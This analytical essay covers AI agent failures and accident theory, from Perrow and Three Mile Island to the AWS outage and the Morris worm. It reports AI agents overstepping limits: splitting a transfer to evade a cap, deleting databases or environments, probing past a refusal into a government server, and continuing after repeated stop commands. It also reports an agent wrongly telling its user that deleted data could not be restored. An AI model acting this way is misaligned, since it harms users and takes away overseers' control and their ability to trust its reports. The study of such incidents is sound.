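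The researchers wrote 250 transfer requests of five kinds. Some were plain, and others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic first, or claimed administrative authority or an emergency. Two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received each request under three conditions. In the first, the model could only answer in text. In the second, it had a tool for making transfers, and the simulator recorded rule violations but let them go through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the simulator blocked violations. The requests and rules were the same for both models in every condition, for a total of 1,500 runs.

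The text columns below show the share of answers that recommended breaking the rules. The tool columns show the share of runs in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, text | Llama 3.1, tools | Mistral 7B, text | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
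| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

One request was for a $2,000 transfer. When the model could only reply in text, it answered that this was over the limit. When it had the transfer tool and nothing blocked its actions, it proposed two separate transfers and made them, each for $1,000. Nobody had suggested splitting the money, and the rules forbade it.

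In text, Llama 3.1 complied perfectly, but Mistral 7B sometimes gave advice that broke the rules, although the abstract claims perfect compliance for both. Yu and colleagues attributed most of those answers to Mistral misreading the rules. In emergencies, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools. Llama 3.1 broke them far less often in emergencies than with plain requests, so pressure does not explain its behaviour.

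The model in the text condition had no transfer tool, so it couldn't make a forbidden transfer, and its score for forbidden transfers was zero by design. It could only have shown a related failure, such as advising the customer to split the payment. Refusing may also be easier when the model can't carry out the request. A closer comparison would have asked the text-only model to write the exact commands it would issue if it had the tool. If the same violations had appeared in those commands, the tool would only have exposed a tendency the model already had.

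Yu and colleagues' comparison of attempted and completed violations also has a weakness, because the difference may only reflect how they divided the runs. When a request required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. They take the difference as a sign that blocking hides bad behaviour. But half of those 100 runs took place in the condition with blocking, and 41 is exactly half of 82.

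The experiment covers one task and two models that are now old, and Yu and colleagues say they designed the requests as stress tests, so the rates will be higher than in everyday use. It is still good evidence that Llama 3.1's refusals in conversation did not predict what it would do with a tool, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that having the tool made the model behave worse.

### Access given, inherited and found

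Real agents have also gone beyond what anyone permitted, and they have come by the necessary access in different ways.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The product gave the agent direct access to the production database, which held the live records. Lemkin had declared a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing, but it ran destructive commands and deleted the data. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the database.

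Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that it should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Masad treated the agent's access as a fault in the product, which seems right. Wang and colleagues describe a ban typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Lemkin typed his freeze into the same conversation as all his other instructions, and it did not reduce what the agent could reach.

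In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, gave the company's coding agent, Kiro, a bug to fix. Changes to live systems normally required two people to sign off, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access. Kiro's fix was to delete the environment and create it again. This caused an outage of about 13 hours in mainland China for one service that customers used to track their costs.

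The *Financial Times* published the story in February 2026. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame and said the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the outage, whatever Kiro decided. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment alone, but that does not show how likely an engineer would have been to choose such a drastic remedy for a bug. The outage required both the excessive access and the decision to use it. It resembles Hardy's case because the permissions belonged to a person whom Amazon trusted with them, and the system could not detect that Kiro was now making the decisions.

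In June 2026, an OpenAI agent found its own access during an internal evaluation in which models looked up answers to questions about Australia. Its task was to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent could use the internet and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to a portal of statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

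The portal, which publishes totals for researchers, refused the agent some of what it asked for. OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent then found it could send instructions through the public reporting page and make the server carry them out, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or credentials, deleted anything or given itself a way back in.

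Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "Our models took actions we did not intend." Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, agreed that the impact was relatively minor.

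The break-in was "accidental" in the sense that nobody at OpenAI ordered it, but the agent reached the server's files by looking for a way past a refusal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that blocks had been telling the agent "no". The portal's owners meant a refusal as a rule, but an agent choosing its next step could treat it as one more failed attempt and try something else.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had known that the agent could run commands on a government server, and the agent's designers could not have learned this by listing every tool and password they had given it. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and notified the government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it spent the intervening weeks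 validating and investigating the facts. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed it the next day, and the agency that runs Medicare did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that, according to Albanese, an investigation will examine why government systems missed the breach.

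### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues' collection of AI incidents includes the Replit and Kiro cases and Andrew Bird's pilates class. The researchers started with 3,754 records from two public databases, searched for those that involved agents, checked the news reports behind them, and kept 695. They define agents broadly, including chatbots, smart speakers and Tesla's Autopilot as well as language models with tools. The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

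They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. The most common kind, with 261 incidents, was a boundary violation, in which the agent accessed or did more than its user thought they had delegated. In 44 incidents, authority granted for one purpose later spread to others, as happened with Kiro.

Wang and colleagues also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 of them, the user took part in each of the system's actions. In the other 242, the system worked on its own between the points where a person was involved. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, a boundary violation might be an image editor lightening an Asian student's skin and giving her blue eyes when she asks for a more professional headshot. At high autonomy, it might be an unwanted purchase, as when a journalist asked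 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

More autonomy also left people less time to react. In 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those were at high autonomy. Even when there was time, stopping the agent could be difficult. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, using her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 messages. The damage was also harder to repair. A chatbot's false statement can in principle be corrected, but an agent from Google that was trying to clear one project's cache wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

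Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed, not only on the model inside it. They use the eggs as an example. If Operator had only been able to report what it found, the same request would have produced a list.

That is very plausible, but a collection of incidents can't prove it. No two cases involve the same model and task with different access, and the list of eggs is a thought experiment. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so they involve more capable systems. Nearly two-thirds of the collection was at low autonomy, so the categories were likely to suit those cases. That makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy cases needed no category of their own.

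The simulated bank comes closer to a proper test because Yu and colleagues added a tool while keeping the models and requests the same. Their results support part of the conclusion, since Llama 3.1 used the tool to do things it had refused to recommend in text. The choice of model also mattered a lot. With the same tool, rules and plain requests, Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 63% of runs and Mistral 7B in none.

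## How small faults combine into accidents in complex systems

The gym's booking system lacked one check, and one request got through. Power stations, airliners and cloud computing services have many checks, so a single fault in them usually does little. They still have accidents, which investigators often trace to several small faults, none of which had done much harm alone.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow developed a theory of how small faults combine into accidents, which he published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, summarizes the theory. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so any part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact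 in a way that nobody anticipated and get past the safeguards. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. He calls it normal because it comes from the structure of the system, though he accepts that it may be rare.

In a component failure accident, by contrast, something breaks and the consequences follow in an order that engineers can understand. Perrow says that such accidents are vastly more frequent than system accidents and that people could prevent them.

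### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity is one of two properties Perrow uses to predict which systems will have system accidents. It means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, trouble near the end of the process can upset the beginning. Feedback loops and instruments that measure things indirectly add to this complexity. Perrow calls a system linear if it has little interactive complexity. On an assembly line, for instance, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

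Tight coupling means that one event quickly forces the next, leaving people little time to intervene. The steps have a fixed order, and the only spare time or equipment is what the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise.

Together the two properties make a chart with four cells.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: one failed part can bring down others, but engineers can see why | Nuclear plant: failures interact in obscure ways and spread fast |
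| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: failures are plain and workers can stop the line | University: surprises are common, but a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a decision |

Perrow grouped chemical plants, aircraft and space missions with nuclear plants. He thought that if a system in this group could kill hundreds of people at once, its owners should abandon it, scale it back sharply or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

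### Three Mile Island

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, pressurised water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water. The steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the reactor water at the right pressure.

1. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. The probable cause was water leaking into an air line, which had happened at least twice before.
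2. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor water could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. Control rods then dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive decay went on producing about 6% as much heat as before.
3. Backup pumps started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Operators missed the warning lights, one of which was behind a maintenance tag, and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident.
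4. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the power that had opened it was off, so the operators assumed that it had shut.
5. Emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. No instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. Their training had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, and they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.
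6. About a minute later, steam bubbles began to form in the reactor and push water up into the pressurizer. Its level kept rising while the core was losing water.
7. The main coolant pumps, which were now pumping steam as well as water, shook so badly that the operators switched them off. The top of the core came out of the water and overheated.
8. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one, and the leak stopped. They waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up.

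More than half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, but very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose for the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow counts four failures and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. A week after the accident, the regulator's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (NRC, 1979) listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures. The number depends on where one failure ends and the next begins. Some failures also mattered less than others. Investigators concluded that the closed valves in step 3 distracted the operators but did not significantly change the outcome.

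Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* says the accident "was not a preventable one", but it also contains good evidence that it could have been prevented. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, events at the two plants were virtually identical for the first 20 minutes. Then an operator at Davis-Besse realised what was wrong. That reactor was also running at only about 9% capacity, against 97% at Three Mile Island.

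An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox had sent to Davis-Besse wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers about cutting the flow of emergency cooling water too early. The memo passed between departments for months, and the company sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident. An engineer at another utility had described nearly the same sequence of events in a report. The President's Commission on the accident found that the company and the regulator had disregarded several such warnings.

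Perrow replies that warnings are easy to pick out afterwards. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a workable system for analysing them. That is a reasonable defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the accident could not have been prevented. Some engineers had foreseen the sequence, although the people who had to deal with it that morning had not, and leaving the emergency pumps on would have kept the accident small.

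### Why review cannot cover every combination

A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts (20 × 19 ÷ 2). An engineer who spent an hour on each pair would finish in about five weeks. But an accident may involve three parts, or seven, and 20 parts can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more (2²⁰, minus the empty group and the 20 single parts). At an hour each, these groups would take one engineer more than 500 working years. A system with 30 parts has more than a billion such groups.

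Most combinations of faults are harmless because the faults can't affect one another. If 20 machines stand in a line and each affects only the next, engineers have just 19 neighbouring pairs to consider. They can rule out nearly all combinations in a linear system like this, but in an interactively complex system they can't be sure which ones are safe to ignore.

Combinations of faults can be common in a system even when an engineer could correctly dismiss each one as unlikely. Suppose a system has 20 parts, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty on a given day, independently of the rest. Any particular pair will be faulty together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But there are 190 possible pairs, so at least two parts will be faulty together on about 1.7% of days, or six days a year.

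Faults that share a cause coincide more often than independent faults do. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the seals off three newly installed oil plugs. The second and third engines were supposed to protect against the failure of the first.

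### Faults that wait

If coincidences are so common, most of them must do no harm. Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, explained why in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a series of short numbered claims about safety in fields such as health care, transport and power generation.

He argues that complex systems always contain latent faults, which do nothing until particular conditions occur. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to foresee how any one of them might contribute to an accident. The set of faults also keeps changing as people replace equipment and reorganise work. A complex system therefore runs "as a broken system" nearly all the time. It keeps working because it has backups and the people who work in it make up for its flaws.

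Cook also holds that equipment or people stop most sequences of events that could lead to disaster, so a disaster takes several small failures, each necessary but none sufficient alone. He concludes that it is a mistake to look for the "root cause" of an accident.

The treatise makes these general claims with little data, and some of them don't hold in every case. One failure can be enough to cause an accident where there are few defences, as the missing check at the gym was. Having many causes also doesn't mean investigators should treat them all alike. If engineers made one of the 20 parts completely reliable, they would rule out 524,287 of the 1,048,555 groups, or about half, and some parts are much easier to fix than others. For example, writing a clear instruction about the emergency pumps would have taken very little effort.

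### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Perrow and Cook both attribute accidents to failures. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, points out that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. Dulac and colleagues use the example of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its landing legs most likely produced a false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had learned that this signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the craft fell to the surface.

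The legs unfolded properly and the software followed its specification. The designers had made a wrong assumption about how the two would work together, and testing either of them alone would not have revealed it. A backup copy of the software would not have helped either, since it would have shut down the engines at the same signal. If the wrong assumption also counts as a failure, then "failure" covers any reason for an accident, and the advice to build more reliable parts loses its meaning.

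The designers Leveson described could have found their mistake by studying the legs and the software together. John Downer, a British sociologist, argues that even this kind of study could not prevent some accidents. In a 2011 article he described "epistemic accidents", which happen because a reasonable belief held by engineers turns out to be false. Every design rests on theories and tests that might be wrong in ways nobody yet has reason to suspect.

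Downer's main case is a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight in which a Boeing 737 lost a large part of its roof in the air. The pilots landed it, but a flight attendant died. Boeing's engineers had expected a crack in the skin to grow until it reached a reinforcing strip, then turn and open a small flap that would let the air out gradually. Instead, many tiny cracks around the rivets joined up. Accidents of this kind don't depend on interactive complexity or tight coupling, and Downer expects more of them in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

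It is hard to show that any particular accident was unforeseeable in this strong sense. The official investigation into the Aloha flight blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. Downer's general point holds even if the investigation was right, because engineers can't check for an error in something they have good reason to believe. But it doesn't establish how often such errors occur.

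### The AWS outage of October 2025

In October 2025 a fault in conventional software disrupted much of Amazon's cloud for more than 14 hours. The software's goal was simply to keep a list of addresses up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) explains the sequence in detail, although it is the company's account of its own failure.

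DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon's customers and many of Amazon's other services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, and gets back the addresses of machines that can take the request. These addresses change all the time, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans for spreading traffic across the available machines. Programs called Enactors applied the plans to each of the service's endpoints, the names through which other programs reach it. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate locations so that updates would continue if one stopped.

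The fault was a race condition, meaning the result depended on the order in which operations happened to finish. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence is the one AWS describes.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100. It checks once that this is newer than the plan in force, then starts applying it, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner carries on producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
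3. Enactor B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date, so nothing stops it.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Since plan 100 is now the live plan, every address for the endpoint disappears.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

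This resembles the loss of Mars Polar Lander. Deleting old plans and retrying after a delay were each sensible, but the instructions for the two did not fit together. AWS had considered what would happen if two Enactors worked at the same time, and had made each update a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. That dealt with one kind of conflict. The conflict that caused the outage also required one Enactor to be very slow while the other was cleaning up. Counting combinations of parts therefore understates the work of a review, because it leaves out order and timing.

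DynamoDB's addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored them by 2:25 a.m. By then the trouble had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks, which needed DynamoDB. During the outage the leases began to expire. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the software, which had re-established all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

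Next, the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines fell behind. Some machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The load balancers, which share out traffic, removed working equipment, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after they had repaired the original fault.

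Perrow's two properties describe this well. The interactions were obscure, and for hours each problem set off another faster than people could intervene. But some connections were looser, so virtual machines already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Services outside Amazon also suffered, including the messaging app Signal, which was down for hours according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

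### Do reliable systems fail through their safeguards?

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, noticed a pattern in AWS's reports. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), he proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either someone intervening by hand to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behavior from a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability.

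He gave three examples from AWS. In 2017 an engineer looking into a slow billing system set off an outage of the storage service S3. In 2015 healthy DynamoDB servers took themselves out of service under a procedure that he presumed was meant to tolerate faults. The 2012 example involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of other servers.

The 2025 outage arguably fits the part of Hochstein's conjecture about reliability subsystems. AWS ran several Enactors for resilience, and the race could not have happened with only one. But keeping the addresses current is also part of DynamoDB's ordinary work, so it is debatable whether the software was mainly for reliability. The health checks that removed working equipment are a clearer example, although they went wrong hours after the outage began. The conjecture still covers them because its wording is "involve". A stronger version,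 that major incidents *begin* in parts added for reliability, would fit this outage only if the Enactors count as such parts. The part about manual interventions doesn't apply, since the engineers' interventions ended the trouble.

One more case that fits is weak evidence, however, because a large cloud service contains so many backups, monitors and automatic repairs that almost any major outage will involve some of them. Perrow similarly criticizes accident investigators for blaming conditions A and B without looking at the plants that had both and no accident. AWS commits to publishing summaries only for incidents that affect customers broadly and significantly, so its reports leave out the times when the same safeguards worked.

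Even if the conjecture is true, the safeguards may be well worth having. A system might have 100 outages a year without automatic repair and three with it: one that the repair software fails to prevent and two that it causes. The software then causes two-thirds of the remaining outages, even though it has cut the total by 97%.

Some safeguards may also have done more harm than good. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that designers had added as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that backups can backfire because they add complexity, each person may leave a check to somebody else, and a sense of safety encourages managers to run the system harder. Dulac and colleagues say that something like this happened before the space shuttle *Challenger*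 broke up in 1986, because officials who approved the launch in cold weather were counting on a second seal to hold if the first failed.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that repair computer systems. Hochstein expects some companies to let agents respond first when something breaks, with permission to make changes, and he expects this to work in many cases. He predicts that an incident will eventually be too hard for the agents, and that their repairs will make it worse before any person is involved. People will then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents did about it, perhaps while the agents are still trying to fix it. This is a forecast, but there was a small example at Amazon in December 2025, when Kiro deleted an environment to fix a bug and the resulting outage did more damage than the bug.

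### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers thought that Perrow had paid too little attention to dangerous work that goes well. From the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including two US aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They credited the safety of these organisations to leaders who put safety first, constant training, learning from mistakes, and backups for both equipment and staff. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier could call off a landing.

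That last example is an answer to a dilemma in Perrow's theory. A tightly coupled system needs fast decisions from the centre, but a complex one needs decisions from the people closest to the problem, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could combine the two. Dulac and colleagues reply that the sailor's decision is unusually simple, since junior staff can only abort a landing, which is the safe choice. They also say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities.

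Dulac and colleagues mainly object that the organisations in these studies are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay or divert its planes. La Porte himself, with Paula Consolini, wrote that such organisations understand almost every technical aspect of their work. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of these systems supports Perrow's theory.

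Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

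Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained such events better, and that organisations often fail to learn from them, partly because groups within them have their own interests to protect. This counts against the idea that good habits are enough to prevent accidents. But no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and somebody did stop the fighters. Sagan's cases can't settle the matter alone, because the two schools disagree about whether a near miss is evidence of danger or of working defences.

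### Can the theory be wrong?

The dispute about air traffic control shows a weakness in Perrow's categories. He listed the features of each category but gave no way to measure them, so different people can classify the same system differently. If critics name a complex, tightly coupled system with a good safety record, a defender can reclassify it as loosely coupled. Perrow says that new separation rules and narrower routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control. This may well be true, but if defenders reclassify every exception, the theory makes no predictions.

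His use of the terms has varied. In the 1981 article he wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if these were one property. He also decides afterwards which accidents count as system accidents. He says Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. Yet he counts Three Mile Island, although the reactor's maker had a written warning about the operators' crucial error.

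The remedy is to classify systems before looking at their accidents. Perrow cites Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who did this for chemical plants by finding ways to measure complexity and coupling. He reports that their results supported and extended his theory. This is encouraging, though it is Perrow's own account and concerns one industry.

In 1981, Perrow predicted another 16 or so serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. This forecast is hard to test because near accidents are hard to count. But the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, and it credits the reforms that followed, including better training and instruments, with making reactors much safer. Civil aviation has also become safer, even though Perrow put aircraft in his most dangerous category.

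### What survives

Many people feared that computers would fail around the world when the year 2000 arrived. Some did, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow later took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He also wrote that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so, and that nuclear plants might eventually do the same. These concessions greatly weaken the claim that such accidents "cannot be prevented".

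Two parts of the theory hold up well. The arithmetic shows that designers of an interactively complex system can't examine every way its parts might combine, whatever one thinks of the four cells. Coupling affects how far a bad combination spreads and how long people have to stop it, as the AWS outage showed. Neither point can be used to predict how often accidents will happen, so "inevitable" can mean only that the chance of one never quite reaches zero.

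Dulac and colleagues think that Perrow became too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, backups. Backups add parts, which creates more ways for faults to combine. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or shape two plugs differently so that nobody can connect them wrongly. Some measures work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident. For example, designers can equip a ship with lifeboats without listing every way it might sink.

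AWS used both approaches after its outage. It switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition, which addressed the known combination of faults. It also began work on limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and on slowing incoming work when a queue grows long. These limits loosen the coupling, so they should also help against combinations that AWS has not foreseen.

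## How connections carry one system's actions to others

Amazon could switch off its faulty DNS automation worldwide because it owned all of it. When connected systems belong to different people, nobody can switch them all off. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, cover only agents that one organisation sets up and oversees, not those that separate organisations deploy. Even within one organisation, they warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They expect coordination problems to multiply between organisations. Each designer can test one system thoroughly without ever seeing the others it will interact with.

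### Two booksellers and a book about flies

The simplest case involves only two programs. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen reloaded the page for days until he worked out the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook, making its copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned, if anyone placed an order, to buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

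Both rules are reasonable for a seller who looks at one of them. Together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both copies went up by almost 27% a day. When the laboratory first looked, bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, on 18 April, its price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook followed to $134.97. Starting from $134.97, the same two rules would need about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to get back to the peak. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price at $237.19 on 23 April. (The old multipliers don't produce that figure from $106.23, so one of the sellers may have changed a rule.)

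The price rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had added less than 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A ceiling of $500 in either one would have stopped the rise, even if the seller who set it did not know the other rule existed.

Wikipedia's editing bots are a larger but disputed example. Volunteers write these programs independently to do chores such as fixing links. Yasseri (2017) reports in *Never mind killer robots* that he and his colleagues found pairs of bots that had been undoing each other's edits for years without anyone noticing. He blames the lack of coordination between the people who ran them. Later that year, R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined such edits and found that real conflicts were rare,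 so the number of reversals doesn't show how often bots conflict. Most of the reversals were routine upkeep, as when one bot updates a link that another bot had set correctly before a page moved.

### When a cascade dies out

The booksellers' problem grew but stayed between the two of them. In a larger network, a cascade (a chain in which one failure or action sets off others) can also spread to more systems. A branching model is a rough way to think about this spread.

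Suppose each affected system affects *R* others on average. The first affects *R* others, those affect *R*² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + ⋯. When *R* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *R*).

| *R* | Expected number of systems affected |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

Adding links can raise *R*, the average number of other systems to which each affected system passes trouble, even if every link stays as reliable as before. If each system has 10 links and each link has a 5% chance of passing trouble on, *R* is 0.5 and a fault affects two systems on average, including the first. With 18 links per system, *R* is 0.9 and the average total is 10. With 20, *R* is 1 and the average total has no limit.

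A handful of harmless incidents is weak evidence that *R* is safely low, because most cascades can stop early even when *R* is close to or above 1. Suppose each affected system passes trouble to two others 45% of the time and to none the rest of the time. *R* is then 0.9, and 55% of cascades stop at the first system. Cascades still average 10 systems because a small share of them run on for a long time, some past a hundred systems. If the chance of passing trouble to two others rises to 60%, *R* is 1.2, but a cascade still dies out by chance two times in three.

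The model assumes that all systems are alike and that each is either affected or not. It also assumes that each passes trouble on independently of the others, that there are always unaffected systems left to reach, and that nobody repairs anything or changes the links while the cascade runs. Such simplifications are common. According to *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, most work on the spread of computer viruses sorts machines into a few states and reduces the mechanics of transmission to a probability.

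Each of these assumptions fails in some cases. A real network runs out of unaffected machines, which limits the total. Links can also lead back to a system already affected, so the number of affected systems doesn't measure the size of the effect. For the booksellers, that number would have stayed at two while the price rose tenfold. Independence is especially doubtful for AI agents, because many run on the same few language models. An input that misleads one may mislead all the others at the same time, a failure that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse.

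### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. It got in through flaws in a mail program and in a utility for looking up users, and by guessing passwords. Spafford analysed the code in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) and concluded that, if only one version existed, it was "benign in intent". It altered no files except its own and did not send anyone's data elsewhere. But some machines ran so many copies that they could do no other work.

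Morris had tried to prevent multiple copies from running on the same machine, since a second copy gains nothing and uses up processing time. New copies looked for an existing one, and if they found it, one of the two was supposed to quit. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, he expected administrators to make their computers answer falsely that a copy was already there, so he had the program copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". Spafford, working from the code, describes a slightly different rule, in which one copy in seven skipped the check and could never afterwards be made to quit by another copy.

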